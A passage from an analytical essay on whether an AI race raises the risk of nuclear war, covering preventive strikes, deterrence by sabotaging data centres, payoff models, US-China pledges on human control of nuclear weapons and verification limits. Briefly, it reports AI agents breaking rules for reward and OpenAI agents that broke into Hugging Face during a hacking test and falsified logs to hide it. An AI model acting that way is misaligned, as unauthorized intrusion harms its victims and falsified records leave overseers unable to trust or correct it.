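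Rendall and colleagues object that he doesn't explain how this would work. The plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into agreement, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that the winner would want a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has made AI dominance its aim and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe.

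More fundamentally, the proposal could increase the risk of nuclear war. To force a nuclear power to disarm, a coalition would need to be able to find its missiles and submarines or shoot down whatever it launched. A successful first strike requires the same abilities. China and Russia could not tell whether the coalition meant to enforce a treaty or to attack, so they would have strong reason to act before it was ready. The coalition would be less threatening if it offered security guarantees and accepted disarmament itself, but its rivals would have to trust promises that it would soon be able to break.

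### How a race could start a war

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. The argument that a race makes nuclear war more likely has three main premises.

The first risk is that leaders come to fear permanent inferiority. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build advanced AI, and President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Losing the race would be worse than losing most wars if the winner could neutralise every other arsenal.

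The lead might not be worth that much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country may need to be many steps ahead before AI gives it a decisive advantage. Such a lead is hard to keep, because rivals can steal models or learn from their outputs, and the leading companies can't yet stop a determined government from hacking them. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures a nuclear power could use to defeat attempts to disarm it. But leaders may fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage even if that is impossible, and their fear is enough for this premise to hold.

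The next step in the argument is that a country that expects to lose may attack while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, so the precedents are evidence of restraint as much as of temptation.

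A simple calculation shows when the temptation becomes dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that waiting leads to permanent inferiority, *s* the chance that an attack prevents it, and *w* the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. If *L* is the harm a leader expects from inferiority and *N* the harm from nuclear war, attacking looks worthwhile when

*psL* > *wN*

If *p* is 50% and *s* is 60%, both invented values, a leader who thinks inferiority is a tenth as bad as nuclear war would attack only if the chance of nuclear war was below 3%. One who thinks it half as bad would accept a chance of up to 15%. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would probably carry a risk above 3%, but a leader might think that a secret cyberattack would not. Sabotage is therefore a more likely first step than a missile strike, and war could follow if the victim retaliated more strongly than the attacker expected.

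Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that any government would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Taiwan adds to the risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China already claims the island.

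The last premise is that a race leaves less time and trust for diplomacy. Secrecy increases, militaries automate more of their work, and leaders in a crisis have less time for a hotline call. Because governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, two rivals may each believe they would win a war. Better technology also doesn't shorten the time it takes to reach political agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, for example, that no advance in machine learning could by itself persuade the loser of a race not to start a preventive war.

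These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them. Speed and mistrust already cause trouble in nuclear crises, so the steps in the chain that depend on them are the strongest. The weakest step is a leader choosing to attack.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats of sabotage could prevent the race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which any nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. A country would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because it would expect rivals to disable its project. They argue that this deterrence already exists by default, because data centres are easy to spy on and hard to defend.

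The scheme is a ladder of increasingly serious actions. A government would begin with espionage, then secretly damage a rival's training runs, then openly attack its data centres through computer networks or by cutting their power. Missile strikes would be a last resort before wider hostilities. To limit the danger, governments would explain the ladder to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked an ordinary commercial service by mistake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it, and that governments could improve both abilities.

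Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in the scheme, because it might slow a race and leave time to make AI safer, but they doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train powerful models without huge data centres, which would leave no obvious target. Better computer security could also make the milder steps, such as secret sabotage, useless. A government would then have to choose between accepting a project and firing missiles at a nuclear power.

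Deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with missiles safely at sea can wait until an attack has happened and then retaliate, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, with incomplete intelligence about what a data centre is doing. The pressure to act before anyone can be sure creates a new kind of false alarm.

Sabotage is also hard to distinguish from an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are so unpredictable that a cyberattack on one may go unnoticed, and they count this as an advantage. But a government whose most important project fails by accident may blame its rival. The scheme would also delay the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers, which is a problem for anyone who wants the technology in order to prevent nuclear war.

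### When the danger and the benefit arrive

A race to build advanced AI can frighten rivals as soon as they believe it has begun. Any reduction in nuclear risk comes later, and only if the AI works, governments use it to reduce that risk and, when it serves as a mediator or inspector, rivals trust it. Perry World House points out that militaries absorb new technology slowly, which further delays the benefit.

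It is uncertain whether an advanced system would reliably stay within its instructions. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on security incidents in 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. In one incident reported in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face without permission.

An example with invented figures shows how timing affects the choice. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and a ten-year race raises it to 0.7%, adding about 2 percentage points of risk in total. Suppose also that advanced AI would afterwards cut the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.3%, provided that it works (70% likely), rivals trust it (40%) and governments use it for this purpose (50%). The chance of meeting all three conditions is 14%, so the expected benefit is 0.028 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would take about 71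 years to offset the risk added by the race.

Someone who cares about the next several centuries might accept that tradeoff. But governments could develop the same systems more slowly. If a slower approach avoided the added risk and took ten extra years, the delay would reduce the expected benefit by about 0.28 points, while the race would add 2 points of risk. Racing would be better only if it raised the yearly risk by less than about 0.03 points, or if the benefits were much larger or more certain than in this example.

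The calculation leaves out the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI, which Rendall and colleagues consider the gravest danger of a race. It also leaves out the good that advanced AI might do in other fields, such as medicine. Both matter to whether anyone should build advanced AI, but they change its effect on the risk of nuclear war only by speeding up or slowing down its development.

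### If rivals will build it anyway

Supporters of racing reply that restraint is pointless because a rival will build advanced AI anyway. But the evidence that China is racing is weak. Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and actions do not suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. This evidence is mainly about government policy, however, and companies can compete fiercely without a government plan. A rival may also react to what an American company has built, regardless of who funded it.

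Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries, with a score for each outcome. They start with the scores that supporters of racing would give, then lower the score for both countries racing because of the dangers. They also lower the score for racing alone, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

| Outcome for one country | View of those who favour racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the advantage |
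|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, meaning the better one whatever the rival does. But under the final scores, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country that can't influence its rival therefore still has a reason to race.

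Restraint makes sense in this game if it makes the rival sufficiently less likely to race. A country that holds back expects a score of 3 − 3*a*, where *a* is the chance that its rival races anyway. A country that races expects 3 − 2*b*, where *b* is the chance that its rival also races. Holding back is better when *a* is less than two-thirds of *b*. If racing makes a rival 90% likely to race, restraint has to lower that to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that restraint would make rivals substantially less likely to race, and that cooperation would bring further benefits. If those benefits raised the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better against any rival less than 50% likely to race, even if it had no effect on the rival's choice. As they acknowledge, the scores are only a rough ranking, so the result depends mostly on how one expects the rival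 to behave.

Even if a rival is certain to build advanced AI, a country has only a limited reason to build it too. It might need comparable systems to protect its command networks from AI-assisted hacking, and rough equality might reduce the fear that leads to preventive attack. But AI would then be needed to counter a danger that AI had created, which doesn't show that it was needed to reduce the older nuclear dangers. This also doesn't justify trying to lead, since catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier. A country could follow closely enough to avoid being helpless without making its rival fear permanent inferiority.

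A government doesn't need a more advanced model for much of what it would want if a rival went ahead and built one. It can protect its missile submarines, give up launch on warning, improve computer security and test AI inspectors on dummy warheads with existing models. It can also share safety methods with rivals, as the United States did in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

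Some safety research may need frontier models, because methods that work on weaker systems can fail on stronger ones. This is the best argument that preparation eventually requires building more advanced AI, but it is not a reason to build it quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

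## Agreements to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Militaries have begun using AI in nuclear forces without waiting for an agreement on where people must stay in charge. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). Governments have made several promises to keep people in control, but none is legally binding.

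### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. They did not sign a treaty, and neither government committed to changing its equipment, reporting on its software or allowing outside checks.

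Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made declarations, with varying wording, about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a broad joint declaration in 2022. It covers actions critical to informing a decision to use nuclear weapons and those needed to carry it out, so it would apply to warning and analysis as well as to the launch order. Each government judges its own compliance.

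The UN General Assembly addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command in resolution 80/23 of December 2025. The resolution is a recommendation, so it did not change any nuclear power's legal duties, but other states can cite it when they question a nuclear power's plans.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements, which are nearly identical. The quoted passages commit the governments to another exchange by November but do not mention nuclear weapons.

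After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a wider agreement in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a person. Ships have long carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The first version might forbid these guns, while the second probably would not.

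VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi's published remarks called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but did not mention a military rule.

| Promise | Who made it | What it covers | What it requires |
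|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | People make the decision; no checks |
| National declarations | Seven nuclear-armed states | Varies; in some cases the information behind the decision too | Whatever each government takes its own words to mean |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | AI in nuclear command | Nothing legally binding |
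| September 2026 | United States and China | Risks, benefits and incidents of AI in general | Further talks and a communication channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | Major military operations | A person takes part; no published rules |

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who are both responsible for economic policy, led the dialogue. Talks under the trade ministries may be more likely to continue through a military dispute than talks between defence ministries, but their leaders do not control the armed forces whose software is the concern.

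On 10 November, Bessent set out plans for the next exchange. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News gave the meeting date as 27 November, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place that day or produced anything. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen summit a week earlier had brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

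The incident channel also lacks published rules. The Greek site InfoCom, in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would each first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without permission.

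Such a break-in could become a nuclear danger if the agent reached a network that nuclear forces use, because the victim might mistake it for the start of an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A prompt message could explain an alarming event before the other side reacted, as the 1967 hotline message about American aircraft did.

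But a government can report only what it knows. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a company discovers such an intrusion days later, its government's message may arrive after the victim has responded. The victim also has to believe that nobody ordered the intrusion, and a government that had ordered one would have good reason to call it an accident. Technical evidence could help show whether anyone did, though sharing it might expose how the agent worked or how the victim detected it. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

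### What counts as human control

A president could personally order a launch after software had judged that an attack was under way, estimated the losses from waiting and listed three ways to respond. That would meet the 2024 pledge's requirement that a person make the decision, even though software had shaped nearly everything the president knew about the situation.

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls the principle of keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to it. He warns that algorithms may give commanders menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. Software built to rank military responses might not have listed Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis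 in 1962.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, is an extreme case. By most accounts, officers would switch it on in a crisis, and it then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the leadership. If it detected both, a few duty officers in a bunker gained the power to launch. They would still have made the final decision, but they would have relied almost entirely on the system for information about what had happened.

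Conventional operations raise a similar difficulty. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. Approving an operation once and letting software choose a thousand targets would be consistent with Bessent's words. If one of those targets was a nuclear command post, the most important decision in the operation could be made without any person considering it.

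One way to measure human control is by how often the person in charge would reject the software's recommendation to launch when it is wrong. Someone who approves every recommendation adds no protection. A second person helps only if that person has other evidence. Suppose two officers must agree to a launch, and each rejects 80% of wrong recommendations. If they judge independently, they will both approve 4% of wrong recommendations. If they read the same misleading summary, they may both approve nearly 20%.

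A government could estimate *r* by putting false warnings into exercises. If crews rejected all 29 false warnings in a test, the government could be 95% confident that they would reject at least 90% under the same conditions. The exercises would also need to include realistic simulations of real attacks, since a crew that dismissed every warning would score perfectly on the false ones. Even then, the result would probably be too optimistic, because crews that suspect an exercise are under less stress than they would be in a real crisis.

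Automation bias and haste both lower *r*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators can't easily tell which decisions to reserve for people.

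### Turning the principle into rules

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to begin by formally committing, ideally in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, targeting software might be unable to select a known nuclear command post until a senior officer manually approved it.

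Another proposal from 2026 would ban autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. This is more precise than a promise of human control because it names a forbidden act. A victim would usually know that an attack had happened, though a slow cyberattack might go unnoticed. But the victim could not easily show that a machine had chosen the target, and the attacker could claim that an officer had approved it. It would be easier to tell whether a country had broken a ban on all attacks on these systems, but such a ban would also restrict conventional war plans more, which makes it harder to negotiate.

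A partial precedent is the 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants. They exchange lists of these sites every January. A similar list of command posts would be more sensitive, since a rival could use it to choose targets. Governments could list only the posts that their rivals certainly know about, but an agreement that relied on the list would then not protect the hidden ones. Satellites and communication links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces would also cause disputes.

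### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Software is easier to hide than a missile, which needs a factory, a vehicle and a storage site. A government could show inspectors an approved program on one computer and run a different one elsewhere. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can prove that two files are identical, but not that the government has no other program or that it has connected the approved one to its warning system.

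Software updates create a second problem. If a military updated its software every week, 18 inspections a year, as under New START, would cover at most 18 of the 52 versions. A treaty could require advance notice of every update, but engineers sometimes have to fix a security flaw within hours. An update may also change a system's behaviour in ways its developers do not expect.

The trade-off between transparency and security is severe here too, because inspectors who learned where a warning system made mistakes could help their own government deceive the system.

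Even complete access to the code would not show how people use it. An analyst with ten hours to question a program's assessment has more control than one with thirty seconds, even if both use the same program. A government could also remove a required human approval by changing a software setting just before a war. That change may take minutes, whereas building hundreds of extra missiles takes years, and a rival may notice in time to respond.

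### What governments could still check

Procedures leave more evidence than code does. Governments could exchange their rules on who must confirm a warning, what separate evidence that person must see, and who may cancel an order. They could also invite observers to an exercise that uses invented data. A visit would show that crews know the procedure but could not prove that they would follow it in a war.

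Physically separating launch controls from computers is easier to inspect than a restriction written in software. If a launch requires two people to turn keys in a circuit with no connection to the analysis computers, inspectors could examine that circuit without reading any software. The American team that built a warhead detector from simple parts chose them because they are easier to inspect. The separation would prevent software from launching a weapon by itself, but software could still persuade the people with the keys to launch one.

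Storing warheads away from missiles, the strongest form of de-alerting, would go further. Software can't launch a warhead that isn't on a missile, and inspectors can check where warheads are stored without knowing anything about the AI.

Testing standards are a more modest option. Governments could agree to test how any AI used in nuclear warning handles problems such as missing data, contradictory sensor readings and deliberate deception. Each government would run the tests privately, so a rival would have to trust the reported results. The rival might still benefit, because a government that took the tests seriously could find faults that endangered both sides.

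This is the main argument for confidence-building measures that nobody can verify. Chris McGuire, the former official who expects AI to help early warning, thinks a dialogue could serve as one by helping both governments understand the risks of advanced AI. He also thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Leaders have their own reasons to keep the narrowest promise, that humans will control nuclear weapons, since few would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. Officials can also cite a public pledge when they object to a dangerous project inside their own government.

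A promise that is easy to make falsely should not reassure a rival much, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival sees a 10% chance that a government has secretly automated its launch decision. If governments that have not automated the decision always pledge human control, and those that have automated it make the pledge 90% of the time, the pledge should lower the rival's estimate only to about 9%. If the government also accepts inspections of its launch circuits, which an automating government would accept only 30% of the time and other governments would always accept, the estimate should fall to about 3%.

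### Why governments resist binding terms

The Trump administration's stated objections are to limits on AI in general. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But at the White House, Xi called for AI to develop under human control. None of these statements explains why a government would refuse a binding rule that applied only to nuclear launch.

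Bessent argues that requiring a person to take part in major operations has nothing to do with competition over AI. That is true of a rule that requires only a signature. A rule that gave people time to question the software would slow decisions, and both militaries want AI partly for its speed. In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI provides "decision advantage", and Liao says that China's military wants AI to act faster than its adversaries. Each government may fear that it would observe such a rule while its rival secretly ignored it.

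A government would lose the most by promising its leaders time to doubt the software if it relied on launch on warning, which leaves a president only minutes to decide. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A government prepared to wait until it had confirmed an attack would lose little by making that promise.
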